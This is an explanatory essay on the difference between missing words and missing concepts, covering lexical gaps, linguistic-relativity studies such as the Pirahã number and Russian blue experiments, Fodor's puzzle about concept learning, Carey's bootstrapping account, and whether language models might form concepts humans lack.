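# Thinking in words, missing concepts, and whether AI can supply them

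## What is the difference between lacking a word, a concept and a question?

People think with concepts, such as bird, debt or temperature, and do much of their explaining, planning and asking in a natural language such as English or Japanese. Words and concepts do not match one to one, and a person can lack either. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists have long disagreed about how far people's existing words and concepts limit what they can think and ask. Some AI researchers now work on related questions. Systems trained on very large amounts of text may learn to make distinctions that nobody has a name for, and people mostly tell these systems what they want in ordinary words.

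### Words and concepts

A word is a sound, sign or string of letters to which speakers of a particular language attach a settled meaning. A concept is a way of grouping or distinguishing things that a thinker can use again in new cases, with or without a word for it. The English "dog" and the French "chien" are different words for the same concept, and anyone who has that concept can apply it to a breed they have never seen.

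The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also emphasizes reuse, defining concepts as "recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thoughts". Someone who can think that birds fly and that fish swim can also think that birds swim, whether or not it is true. Many theorists hold that having a concept requires being able to recombine it freely in this way. English speakers can hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/ without having any idea of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thought. So a person or machine that sorts things reliably may still lack a concept of them.

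Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives three main answers: a representation in the mind (the default view in cognitive science), an ability (such as telling cats from other things and drawing inferences about them), or an abstract object, roughly the meaning of a word or phrase. A reusable way of grouping things could be any of these. Christopher Peacocke, who takes concepts to be abstract objects, argues that if they were representations in people's minds, there could be no concepts that humans never acquire. He thinks there surely could be, since people may be too limited to acquire them, or the sun may expand before they get that far. Defenders of the representation view reply that a type of representation can exist without any instance in anyone's mind. Both sides therefore accept that there may be concepts nobody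 has.

Words and concepts do not match one to one. The word "bank" can mean the edge of a river or a place that keeps money. Ancient Babylonian astronomers had two concepts of Venus and did not realise that both referred to the same planet. People also seem to have some concepts that they have no word for and cannot readily put into language, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

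### Missing words and missing concepts

A lexical gap is the lack of a word for a concept that people have and can express in a longer phrase. English has no single everyday word for an older brother or a younger one, while Japanese has a word for each. English speakers say "elder brother" when the difference matters. Japanese, in turn, has no single word that exactly matches "brother", according to hellog's *lexical gap (語彙欠落)* (2022), a post on a Japanese blog about the history of English. Such gaps are common among family terms. *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects* (2023) compares eight languages on nine meanings related to "sibling". No language has a concise expression for all nine, though every meaning has one in at least one of the languages.

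Linguists define "lexical gap" differently. Alan Cruse, whose glossary hellog quotes, uses the term only for a missing word that the pattern of the language would lead one to expect. English has such a gap because it has "fly" and "swim" but no equally general verb for an animal's movement over land, only specific ones such as "walk", "run", "hop", "jump", "crawl" and "gallop". The lack of a word for "modem" in Yanomami, a language of the Amazon rainforest, would not count, because modems are foreign to the culture. *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (2022) instead counts a gap wherever a language can express a concept only by freely combining words. It mentions Korean, which has words for cooked and uncooked rice but none for rice in general, and Warlpiri, an Australian Indigenous language that has no word for colour, according to the linguist Anna Wierzbicka.

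Warlpiri has no word for colour, but we cannot tell from a dictionary whether its speakers lack anything more. If they can express the general idea of colour in a phrase, they lack only the word, but if they never treat being red and being green as two values of the same property, they lack more than that.

A person with a conceptual gap lacks the concept itself, so no phrase they could produce would express it. For example, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children seem to have no explicit concept of belief, one they can put into words, until they are between three and four. A two-year-old may watch a grandmother look for biscuits in an empty tin, but cannot explain in any words that she thinks the biscuits are in there.

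Some examples of missing concepts are weaker than they look. In a 2016 reader's comment on the linguistics blog Language Log, the lexicography teacher Jason Siegel distinguishes a missing concept from a missing word. His example of a missing concept is sushi for English speakers at the time of the American War of Independence. His example of a missing word is the difference between a sibling's spouse and a spouse's sibling, since English uses "brother-in-law" for both. The in-law case is clearly a lexical gap. But an English speaker of 1776 who had never thought of sushi already had all the parts of the idea, and could have understood "cold vinegared rice with raw fish" straight away.

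The philosopher Nicholas Rescher (2009) gives a harder case in *The Reach of Ignorance*. Julius Caesar could not have known that his sword contained tungsten, however intelligent he was, because nobody at the time had the idea of tungsten. He could perhaps have said "some metal that no smith has yet separated out", but that phrase fits many metals, and he had no idea of a chemical element with which to narrow it down.

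Rescher also separates two kinds of knowledge that help to explain why examples of conceptual gaps always come from somebody else. Write $K_x$ for "$x$ knows that". Then

$$K_x(\exists y)Fy \quad \text{and} \quad (\exists y)K_xFy$$

are different claims. The formula on the left says that $x$ knows that something or other has the property $F$, and the one on the right says that there is a particular thing of which $x$ knows this. Rescher applies the distinction to unknown facts: people can know that there are facts they do not know, but cannot name one as a fact without thereby knowing it. Something similar holds for concepts. Anyone can be confident of lacking some. With a concept that other people have, there is a way round the difficulty, since a person can borrow the word and admit to not knowing what "entropy" means. With a concept that nobody has, there is no word to borrow.

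### What a question needs

Questions carry assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel's standard definition from 1976, under which a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when that statement is true. "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" presupposes that the USA had exactly one President in that year. People can point out a false presupposition. If one person asks whether there was a quorum at the meeting, another can reply that the meeting did not take place.

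A missing concept causes trouble earlier than a false presupposition does. "What is the boiling point of this liquid?" presupposes that there is a temperature at which the liquid boils. A person who has the idea of temperature but knows little about liquids can ask this and learn that the answer depends on the air pressure. A person without the idea of temperature cannot consider the presupposed statement, and so cannot ask the question. (This follows from Belnap and Steel's definition only with the further premise, which is hard to deny, that asking a question takes some grasp of what it is about.) Such a person can still ask whether one pot feels hotter than another, or how long the liquid must stand over the fire before it bubbles. A cook can do a lot with those questions, as people did before anyone had clearly separated temperature from heat. A child can also repeat the sentence about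 boiling points without understanding it, and may even learn something from the reply.

First Things' *What Science Cannot Know* quotes a passage in which Rescher argues that new scientific questions arise from the answers to earlier ones. He concludes that scientists of a much earlier period, however clever, could not even have understood some later discoveries.

An unformulated problem is a difficulty that people experience but cannot yet state as a question. Suppose two people share a flat and quarrel about the dishes, then about the laundry, then about a gas bill that nobody paid. They settle each quarrel, but the resentment comes back. Months later, it occurs to one of them that noticing and remembering what needs doing is itself work, and they ask for the first time which of them has been doing it.

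The flatmates could have asked "What is wrong with us?" all along, but they would still not have known where to look or how to recognise a good answer. In the philosopher Charles Hamblin's account, a question sets up a choice between the propositions that count as answers to it, and this one leaves that choice almost completely open. A problem can therefore be more or less formulated, and a reasonable working test is whether people can say what kind of thing would count as an answer. The example also shows that an unformulated problem need not come from a missing concept. The flatmates already had the ideas of noticing, remembering and work, much as the English speaker of 1776 already had the ideas of rice, vinegar and fish.

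### What a language model is

A language model is an AI system that developers train to predict text. Its training text is typically a huge quantity of books, web pages and computer code. The model splits text into short pieces, turns each piece into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for every possible next piece. During training, an automatic procedure compares these probabilities with the piece that came next and adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce the error. Developers usually then train the model further to answer questions, reason step by step and act, for instance by running programs.

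An internal representation is a pattern in the numbers a model computes between input and output that carries information about something and affects what the model does next. Developers do not design these patterns. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) attributes them to compression, since a network predicts its data well by compressing it, and a useful way to compress data is to represent the process that produced it. Some patterns seem to reflect features of the world, such as the visual relations between colours, as well as the wording. However, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cautions that such results do not show that the models understand.

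In this procedure, a pattern need not match a word. One pattern may correspond to "dog", another to something that takes a paragraph to describe, and another to no human concept at all, which makes it a machine concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *Position*, start from the premise that humans and machines have differing concepts, and propose new words as a bridge between them. An experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues, reported in Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga*, suggests how hard a model's contents can be to read. The researchers took a model with a trait such as liking owls and had it generate only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those sequences acquired the trait, even after the researchers had filtered out every reference to it. This is good evidence that text can carry information that none of its words express, but it isn't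 evidence of a concept that people lack, since everyone knows what it is to like owls.

### Three claims to test

- The dependence claim: the concepts that people already have limit what they can think in natural language.
- The supply claim: AI can provide the concepts that people are missing.
- The formulation claim: an AI able to reason past human concepts may still leave people unable to say what they want.

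If people can easily make whatever concepts they need, they have less use for concepts from AI and less reason to fear being unable to say what they want. If AI can supply missing concepts and people can learn them, the formulation claim is weaker too, because people could then use those concepts to state their wishes.

The dependence claim is trivial if it means only that nobody can think a thought that uses a concept they lack. It is substantive only if ordinary talk, observation and the recombination of existing concepts do not readily produce the missing one. Cases in which able people had the evidence but stayed stuck until a new concept arrived would support it, as would experiments in which people solve more problems after being given a new word. Evidence that people reason just as well without the words, or form new concepts about as fast as they need them, would count against it.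 The claim concerns concepts and covers only the thinking that people do in language, so it is weaker than the thesis that thinking is silent speech, which few researchers accept.

For the supply claim to hold, an AI has to form a concept that people lack, and people have to be able to take it over. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, doubt that current systems manage even the forming. They separate solving a problem within a given frame from changing the frame, and argue that existing models inherit their concepts from their training data. Their test for a new primitive (a basic unit from which descriptions and solutions are built) has two parts. The primitive must repay its own cost by shortening the solutions to a whole family of tasks, and it must bring some tasks within reach that were out of reach before. To state the latter condition exactly, let $L^B_{\mathcal{L}}(f)$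 be the length of the shortest solution to task $f$ that a search with budget $B$ can find in the language $\mathcal{L}$, and count it as infinite if the search finds none. A new primitive $\pi$ then has to make some tasks go from

$$L^B_{\mathcal{L}}(f)=\infty \quad \text{to} \quad L^B_{\mathcal{L}\cup\{\pi\}}(f)<\infty.$$

This test is useful, but it does not separate concepts from abbreviations. A short name for a long phrase can bring a solution within the budget even though it adds nothing the language could not already express. So an AI could pass by filling lexical gaps, which would be valuable but would not establish the supply claim.

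Better evidence would resemble a thought experiment that Cao and Yang describe, in which a model that has had no exposure to mathematics sees five apples, seven chairs and three people, and forms the concept of number for itself. People would then also have to learn the new concept and use it without the model's help. The claim would be weaker if supposedly new concepts repeatedly turned out to be restatements of old ones, or if they were new but people could not learn them from the model. Judging the claim may also take time, because the value of a new primitive often becomes clear only after people have used it for a while.

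The formulation claim comes mainly from the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* Conitzer asks whether people could give sensible instructions to a superintelligent AI, one far more intelligent than people across the board, leaving aside whether it would obey them. Such an AI would probably have options that human concepts fit badly. Nobody can give a direct example of an option that humans could not have thought of, so Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants. The humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters, as the ants would wish. Then the ants start dying of an infectious disease. The ants have no concept of disease, so they don't wish for the humans to study it.

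A patient can ask a doctor for a cure without knowing what bacteria are, because the outcome is familiar even though the means are not. This works much less well when the outcome is strange too, as in another of Conitzer's stories, where humans have to decide whether ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Evidence for the formulation claim would therefore be outcomes that people could not understand well enough to have a preference about, even if they were willing and well taught.

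The claim would be much weaker if AI understood each subject only about as well as a gifted person could after a lifetime of study, because people could then, with effort and help, still contribute to decisions. Conitzer doubts this, partly because physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of work. It would also help if different minds studying the same world tended to arrive at the same concepts, which alignment researchers call the natural abstraction hypothesis. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes the opposite extreme, where a faithful translation of a human concept into the AI's internal terms might be too long to fit inside the system.

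## Does thinking depend on the words a person already has?

Linguistic relativity is the idea that the language people speak affects how they think. Many writers call it the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis, after the American linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf. In its weak version, a language makes some distinctions easier to notice or remember. In its strong version, speakers of one language cannot entertain some concepts that speakers of another can. Gordon (2004) tested the strong version in *Numerical Cognition Without Words* and set aside concepts such as the quark, because a person can speak perfect English without knowing what a quark is. A fair test needs a concept with a word in the basic vocabulary of one language and no equivalent in another.

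The strong version also combines several claims. People might need language to have a thought, so that anyone who lost their language would lose the thought too. They might need it only to acquire a concept, as many people need a teacher to learn to swim but not to keep swimming. Or they might need words mainly to remember a concept and share it with others. Each claim needs different evidence. If someone loses their language after a stroke but can still do arithmetic, that is strong evidence against the first claim. It is no evidence about the second, because the person learned arithmetic while they could still talk.

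### Numbers without number words

The Pirahã live by hunting and gathering along the Maici River in the Brazilian Amazon, and there were fewer than 200 of them when Gordon visited. Their language has three words for quantities, *hói*, *hoí* and *baágiso*, which Gordon translated as roughly "one", "two" and "many".

Gordon gave seven adults eight tasks, though most of the data came from four men. In the simplest task, Gordon laid out a row of AA batteries and asked the participant to lay out a matching row. Participants did well with two or three batteries, but with more they were right only about 75% of the time. In some of the harder tasks, accuracy on the largest sets fell to zero.

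The errors followed a pattern. The average answer was almost exactly right, but the answers spread out more as the sets grew. If $n$ is the number of objects and $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the answers, then for sets of more than three

$$\frac{\sigma_n}{n} \approx 0.15.$$

With eight objects, a typical answer was therefore off by about one. College students make errors of about the same proportion when they estimate quantities. The Pirahã seemed to estimate as well as anyone, but to have no more exact method. Gordon called this a rare and perhaps unique case of language determining thought.

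Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, returned with more participants and a flat table. They also checked what the three words mean. When they added spools of thread one at a time, all six speakers they asked called a single spool *hói*. When they started with ten and took spools away, speakers used *hói* for as many as six. The words therefore probably mean something like "few" or "fewer", and Pirahã seems to have no way of saying even "exactly one".

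Before asking about the words, the researchers showed 14 adults some spools and asked them to line up the same number of balloons. Nine of the 14 also did the last task in the table.

| Task | What happened to the spools | Correct trials |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Stayed in view in an evenly spaced row | 54 of 56 |
| Uneven | Stayed in view in irregular groups | 50 of 56 |
| Orthogonal | Stayed in view in a row pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
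| Hidden | Disappeared behind a folder | 24 of 56 |
| Nuts in a can | Dropped one by one into an opaque cup | 12 of 36 |

Frank and colleagues conclude that number words do not create the idea of exact quantity. The participants understood that one balloon too many would be wrong, and they matched the number correctly as long as they could line the balloons up with the spools. The researchers describe number words as a "cognitive technology", a tool for keeping track of an exact quantity across time and place.

 

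The two studies disagree about the simplest task. Frank and colleagues suspect that Gordon's batteries rolled about on an uneven surface, but they did not test this, and their own participants all came from one village. People can also match seven balloons to seven spools without any idea of seven, by putting one balloon against each spool. The Pirahã therefore seem to grasp "exactly as many", but may lack a concept of seven that they could use again once the spools are gone. With a number like seven, it is hard to tell whether someone lacks the concept or has it but cannot keep it in mind.

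Participants did poorly on the orthogonal task even though the spools never left their sight. Frank and colleagues point out that people could solve it by keeping their place with their fingers or eyes, but the Pirahã had no practice in doing so. People may need some system of symbols or tallies to work with exact numbers, and spoken number words are the most familiar such system.

Culture could also explain the results, since people who rarely need exact numbers may have neither the words nor the skill. Two findings count against culture as the whole explanation. *Language as a Cognitive Technology* (Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson, 2008) reports that English speakers perform like the Pirahã on matching tasks when they cannot count. *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan et al., 2026) cites a study in which people without number words struggled with exact quantities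 even in a numerate culture.

People seem able to do approximate arithmetic without words for the numbers involved. Speakers of Mundurukú, another Amazonian language, have no words for numbers above five. *Exact and approximate arithmetic in an Amazonian indigene group* (2004) reports that they can compare and add much larger quantities approximately but fail at exact arithmetic with numbers above four or five.

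### Two Russian blues

Russian has no single word for all blues, so speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (2007), Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues tested whether this distinction affects how quickly people tell blues apart. They showed people three blue squares at once and asked which of the bottom two was identical to the top one. On some trials the bottom two were on opposite sides of the *goluboy*/*siniy* boundary, and on others they were on the same side.

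When the blues were very similar, Russian speakers averaged 1,164 milliseconds across the boundary and 1,288 within a category, an advantage of 124 milliseconds. English speakers had no such advantage. The Russian speakers' advantage disappeared when they silently rehearsed a string of digits during the task, which occupies the inner voice, but remained when they kept a spatial pattern in mind instead.

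*What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us* sets out two explanations that the digit rehearsal helps to separate. Years of distinguishing the two blues might have permanently changed how Russian speakers see them, or the words might affect the judgement only while people are making it. Rehearsing digits for a few minutes could hardly undo years of perceptual learning, so the result favours the second explanation.

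However, the effect now looks doubtful. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, point out that the original experiment had only four trials per colour pair. Dark blues are also harder to tell apart on a light background, and the Russian speakers were slower overall, so slow responses to dark pairs within a category could have produced the apparent advantage. With more trials per pair, Martinovic et al. found no speed advantage at the boundary between the two blues, although Russian speakers were faster at the boundary between light blue and green. This was not an exact replication, since their monitor could show only 15 of the 20 original colours, and most of their Russian speakers had grown up bilingual in the Baltic states.

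Martinovic, Delov and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition does not automatically influence perception*, find that early brain responses to colour reflect hue, saturation and contrast, not colour categories. These responses had seemed to offer separate support for the idea that language affects colour perception, because they differed between speakers of different languages.

Even if the original result were right, it would not show that English speakers lack a concept. Winawer and colleagues asked English speakers to sort the same 20 colours into light and dark blue, and the English speakers put the boundary almost exactly where the Russian speakers did. The lexical gap in English could slow anyone down by at most about an eighth of a second.

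Words seem to matter more when people have to remember a colour. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* reviews experiments in which participants briefly saw a colour and then had to pick it out from a pair. English speakers did better when the pair straddled the English boundary between green and blue. Speakers of Berinmo, which divides colours differently, did better across their own language's boundaries. The psychologist Steven Pinker finds such results unsurprising, because someone who remembers both an image and a label has two chances of being right. That is a fair objection to the strong version of linguistic relativity, but it also implies that words help people remember what they have seen.

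### Knowing that someone else is wrong

A false-belief task tests whether a person understands that someone else can be mistaken. Scientific American describes a version that researchers gave to deaf people in Nicaragua. In a series of pictures, two boys put a toy under a bed. One boy leaves the room and the other moves the toy. The participant then chooses the final picture, in which the returning boy looks either under the bed or in the new place. The task requires very little language, so even the participants who had very little could take it.

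Until the 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had no shared sign language. When a school brought deaf students together, they developed a simple one, and the children who arrived in the 1980s and 1990s built it into a full language. *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (Pyers and Senghas, 2009) tested how well people from both groups understood false beliefs. It also recorded whether they used signs for mental states, such as thinking and knowing, when they described short videos.

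*False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* (Tager-Flusberg, 2011) reports that the only participants who passed the false-belief task were members of the younger group who used signs for mental states. When the researchers retested most of the participants two years later, many of the older signers had learned ways to talk about mental states, and they now passed too. They had already spent decades among other people, so social experience alone had not been enough.

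Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, looked at people with even less language. They tested four deaf Nicaraguan adults who communicated with their hearing families through gestures they had invented. These adults could say what another person saw, and could remember what a photograph showed after the scene had changed, but they did poorly on false belief tasks. Lack of schooling cannot fully explain this, because hearing Spanish speakers with almost no schooling did better, although not all of them passed. Four people is a very small group, but within it the difficulty was specific to beliefs.

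Deaf children who learn language late provide similar evidence. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes studies in which the children's vocabulary and their grasp of sentences that contain another sentence predicted their success, even on tasks that used as little language as possible.

These results support the claim that people need language to acquire an explicit concept of false belief. It is less clear whether the words themselves help or the information people get through them, because someone who learns a verb for "think" can also be told what others think. Tager-Flusberg adds that the older signers may have had an implicit understanding all along. Toddlers look towards the place where a mistaken person will search, even at an age when they cannot yet give the right answer in words. Nobody had run that test in Nicaragua when Tager-Flusberg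 was writing.

### Thinking after language is lost

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, often a stroke. Some people with severe aphasia can still calculate and reason. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson made this evidence a central part of their case in the 2024 paper *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. Fedorenko and Gibson also worked on the 2008 Pirahã study, so their position allows for number words as a tool.

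Their other main evidence comes from brain imaging. Hearing or reading sentences activates a network of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. Non-verbal tasks that involve numbers or other people's actions or beliefs do not activate this network. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, quotes their conclusion that "language is not necessary for any tested form of thought". They accept that language has transformed human culture by passing on knowledge, but hold that it reflects the sophistication of human thinking rather than having produced it.

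Lupyan et al. disagree, also citing aphasia. In studies they mention, people with aphasia did worse on non-verbal reasoning and had trouble attending to one feature at a time, such as the colour that cherries and bricks share. Experiments on people without brain damage support their view. Categories are easier to learn when they have names, and interfering with people's use of language makes rules harder to learn.

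The two sets of findings on aphasia are compatible. If even a few adults reason well with almost no language, language is not necessary for that reasoning in adults. An average deficit across a group of patients is weaker evidence, because a stroke can also damage neighbouring areas that have other functions. Such a deficit is still consistent with language making reasoning easier.

Lupyan et al. have a better reply to the brain imaging evidence. They argue that with practice, language processing comes to occupy its own specialised brain areas, but that this does not make the rest of thinking independent of language. An adult may solve a problem without activating the language network and still rely on distinctions learned through language. Imaging cannot show where those distinctions came from, because it only records brain activity during the task.

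Theory of mind, the ability to understand what others think and believe, is the clearest example. Lupyan et al. note that people with aphasia show no pronounced deficit in it. Together with the Nicaraguan results, this suggests that people need language to acquire the concept of false belief, but can still use the concept after losing most of their language.

The dispute is therefore partly about what to call the same facts. If a child gets a concept only because other people have a word for it and teach it, Fedorenko's group can call this communication, and Lupyan's group can call it language shaping thought. The two groups do disagree about how much of human reasoning children would develop anyway. Evidence from adults cannot establish Fedorenko and colleagues' claim that language only reflects human sophistication.

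### Evidence from language models

Lupyan et al. and Rothschild both draw on language models. Rothschild argues that the AI systems that reason well across many subjects are those trained extensively on language, and that language helps because it is so compact. *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, while 30 seconds of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5. A sentence leaves out most of the detail in a scene and keeps what people care about, so there are far fewer possibilities to consider when working out what follows. Lupyan et al. add that vocabularies are built up over many generations, so almost anyone can learn number words even though hardly anyone could invent them.

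Pinker argued that thought doesn't need to be compressed into words, because the parts of a brain can exchange huge amounts of information directly. Rothschild replies that the hard part is drawing conclusions from all that detail, however fast it travels. This is a plausible reason words might help even a person thinking alone.

Language models are limited evidence about people. Rothschild treats them as proof that learning from language *can* produce broad reasoning, but leaves open how far this is true of humans, who read far less and can also see, touch and move. A model also learns a language and a vast number of facts at the same time, so it is unclear which of the two explains its success. Lupyan et al. say the most direct test would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. They predict that the networks trained without language would struggle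 with the more distinctively human kinds of reasoning.

*Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) emphasises the parts of thinking that language does not account for. Infants and animals make sensible predictions in situations they have never met, and mice find their way around obstacles and traps without language. Tenenbaum argues that brains do this by building models of the world and running them forward to see what would happen.

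A good example is judging whether a tower of blocks will fall. Researchers wrote a program that reconstructs the tower in three dimensions and simulates the next few moments with approximate physics. Its predictions closely matched people's judgements. Tenenbaum and colleagues then gave people only a verbal description of some blocks on a table and asked which colour would mostly fall off if someone bumped it. They had a language model translate the description into a simulation, then ran it. The results matched people's answers almost as closely as before. In this account, the words specify the scene and a non-verbal process works out what happens.

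Tenenbaum also cites failures of language models on simple tasks, but these examples date from 2024 and 2025, so they are a poor guide to current systems. The argument from infants and animals does not depend on them.

### Which thinking needs words

People don't need language for many kinds of thinking. Without words, people and many animals can estimate quantities, predict how objects will move and pursue goals. People can also match sets exactly while the objects are in front of them, and work out what someone else can see. Some adults can still calculate and reason after losing most of their language.

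People appear to need words, or some other system of symbols, to keep track of exact numbers above about four once the objects are out of reach. They also seem to need language to acquire an explicit concept of false belief, though perhaps not to keep it. The evidence for other concepts is thinner. Many abstract concepts plausibly depend on language too, since few people could work them out alone, but researchers have tested only a handful.

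This evidence gives some support to a narrower version of Whorf's claim. People can form concepts their language has no words for, but some concepts are very hard to acquire without help from other speakers. In most of these studies, the missing concept already existed in another language, and participants could in principle have learned it from someone. The younger Nicaraguan signers were an exception, because earlier signers had no signs for "think" and "know" to teach them. They developed those signs among themselves.

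## How can a mind gain a concept it cannot yet express?

Like the younger Nicaraguan signers, the first people to have concepts such as debt or temperature had nobody to learn them from. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for decades that learning cannot explain how anyone gets such a concept, because they would need to have it already to learn it.

### Fodor's puzzle

Fodor pressed this argument against the psychologist Jean Piaget in 1975, at Piaget's debate with the linguist Noam Chomsky at Royaumont Abbey. Piaget thought that children's thinking develops in stages, each bringing concepts the child could not have had before. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026), a study of whether a small language model can discover zero, quotes Fodor's description of this view, in which the logic of each stage "is weaker than the logic instantiated by" the next. Piaget held that children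 advance by forming hypotheses and correcting them when experience contradicts them. According to *Fodor and the innateness of all (Basic) concepts*, Fodor objected that Piaget had not explained where the concepts in those hypotheses came from.

The argument has four steps:

1. Learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about it and testing that hypothesis against experience.
2. A learner can only state a hypothesis in concepts the learner already has.
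3. A correct hypothesis about the new concept has to express that concept.
4. So the learner could already express the concept, and has learned only that it is the right one.

*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) illustrates this with a typical laboratory task. An experimenter shows people various shapes and tells them which ones are "daxes", and they eventually work out that a dax is anything small or red. They have learned what a new word means, but they could not have considered that answer without already having the ideas of "small", "red" and "or". Fodor would say they have settled on a belief without gaining a concept.

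The concept "small or red" is built from simpler concepts, but "dog" may not be. Cain, in *Pinker on Extreme Nativism*, uses "dog" to work through the argument. If no combination of simpler concepts means "dog", a learner's only correct hypothesis is that the word applies to dogs, and nobody can consider that hypothesis without already having the concept. The argument's scope therefore depends on how many concepts are built from simpler ones. Fodor thought that very few are, apart from technical ones such as "prime number", because attempts to define ordinary words kept failing. In 1981 he concluded that nearly all concepts expressed by a single word are innate, even "carburettor", though he added, "I am not convinced myself." In 2008 he went further and argued that people cannot learn even a complex concept such as "green or triangular". Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*,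 reject that further claim.

Fodor accepted that people come to use concepts they could not use as babies, such as the concept of a carburettor, but he denied that they get them by reasoning from evidence. He distinguished learning a concept from acquiring it in some other way, such as through a blow to the head. Experience might also trigger a concept without being evidence for anything. In 2008 he suggested that people first learn a stereotype, of dogs for example, and that a purely biological process in the brain then produces the concept.

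The developmental psychologist Susan Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, agrees with Fodor that most single-word concepts cannot be defined in terms of simpler ones. But she argues that not all learning is hypothesis testing, and that people can build new concepts in ways other than logically combining old ones. Indigo buntings, for example, migrate by the stars, and they learn which way is north without comparing hypotheses. A young bird finds the point around which the night sky turns and remembers the stars near it. If researchers raise the bird in a planetarium where the sky turns around a different point, it later treats that point as north.

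Rule and Piantadosi doubt that the bird has a concept of north, since it may use this information only to navigate. Carey's kangaroo example is less open to this doubt. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time can form a new concept, roughly "the same kind of animal as that one", and leave open what makes an animal a kangaroo. Fodor could call this triggering, but either way the person can now think about kangaroos and could not before.

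### Counting before knowing what the numbers mean

Nobody can point to an exact number the way they can point to a kangaroo. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, Carey (2011) explains how children get such concepts through a process she calls "Quinian bootstrapping", after the philosopher W. V. Quine. They first learn a set of placeholder words that mean little beyond their relations to each other, then gradually work out what the words stand for.

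Carey finds three ways of handling quantity in young children who have not yet learned how counting works:

- They can keep track of up to three or four separate objects, but have no symbol for how many there are.
- They can estimate larger quantities, but not precisely enough to tell 10 from 11.
- They can use grammar to distinguish one thing from several. Some languages also have special forms for two or three.

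None of these can express exactly ten.

American middle-class children can usually recite the first few number words shortly after their second birthday, and can point at objects one by one as they recite. To find out what they understand, the psychologist Karen Wynn used the "give me N" task, in which an experimenter asks a child for a particular number of objects. Zeng and colleagues note that many children can count to ten before they can reliably give the number requested.

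Children learn the meanings of number words in order. A young two-year-old typically knows what "one" means and thinks every other number word means something like "some". Seven to nine months later the child works out "two", and after that "three" and then "four". A child at the "two" stage behaves consistently across tasks. For example, the child cannot say how many objects there are after someone adds one to a set of five.

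About a year and a half to two years after they start reciting, children understand how counting works in general. They do not have to learn "five", "six" and "seven" separately in the way they learned the first few. Carey thinks they get there in four steps:

1. The child memorises the list "one, two, three, four, five..." with no more idea of its meaning than if it were "a, b, c, d, e...".
2. Separately, the child learns to apply "one" to any set that matches a remembered set of one object, "two" to any set that matches a remembered pair, and so on up to "four".
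3. The child notices that counting a set of three ends on "three", which is also the word for a set of that size. This prompts a comparison between the order of the words and the order of the sets, each of which has one more object than the last.
4. The child concludes that the same holds for the rest of the list, so that the next word always means one more.

The child can now use "seven" for exactly seven things, but this concept of number covers only the words in the child's own list. Children realise only later that there is no highest number. Fractions take much longer, because they conflict with the idea that every number has a next one. Carey reports that about half of the students who take the SAT, an American college entrance exam, do not understand fractions and decimals.

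A formula can also serve as a placeholder. Many schoolchildren have a single idea of heaviness that combines weight and density, and will say that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing. If a teacher tells them that density is weight divided by volume, they understand only that something equals something else divided by something. They also can't state a general rule about which objects float, because the rule depends on the distinction they lack.

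Carey describes a curriculum by Carol Smith that helps children distinguish weight from density. A child who says that a grain of rice weighs 0 grams has to explain why 50 grains weigh something. Later, the children work with drawings of dots in boxes. The number of boxes represents an object's volume, the number of dots its weight, and the number of dots per box its density. The children can then see how two objects of the same size can have different weights.

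### Does bootstrapping assume what it should explain?

The philosopher Georges Rey argued that bootstrapping does not answer Fodor. People can only draw an analogy between two things they already represent. To notice that each set has one more object than the last, a child seems to need the idea of "one more", which is what counting is supposed to teach. The sets from one to four also fit many other rules, including one where the number words repeat in a cycle, like the hours on a clock, and start again after "six".

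Carey agrees that an analogy needs two existing structures, but points out that the child has spent more than a year building them. These are the memorised list and the meanings of the words up to "four". To compare the small sets, the child only has to see that taking two objects from three leaves one, which young children can do without number words. The child then concludes only that adding an object and counting again will lead to the next word. This is a much weaker claim than mathematicians' idea of a successor, which generates numbers without end.

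This is a good answer to the charge that the child must already have the finished concept to learn it. Carey has less to say about why children settle on the right rule. She replies that every theory of learning has this problem, and that a real learner considers few alternatives because the structures rule most of them out. That is plausible, but it does not explain exactly how the structures do this.

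Carey cites evidence from Alex, a grey parrot that Irene Pepperberg trained for about 30 years. Alex could use the words "one" to "six" for sets of objects and had learned to name the written numerals 1 to 6. Pepperberg then taught him names for the numerals 7 and 8, and that 6 is smaller than 7 and 7 is smaller than 8. She never showed him which quantities 7 and 8 stood for. The first time someone showed him seven objects and asked how many there were, he gave his word for seven. When asked to pick out sets of seven or eight blocks by colour, he was right on 11 of 12 trials.

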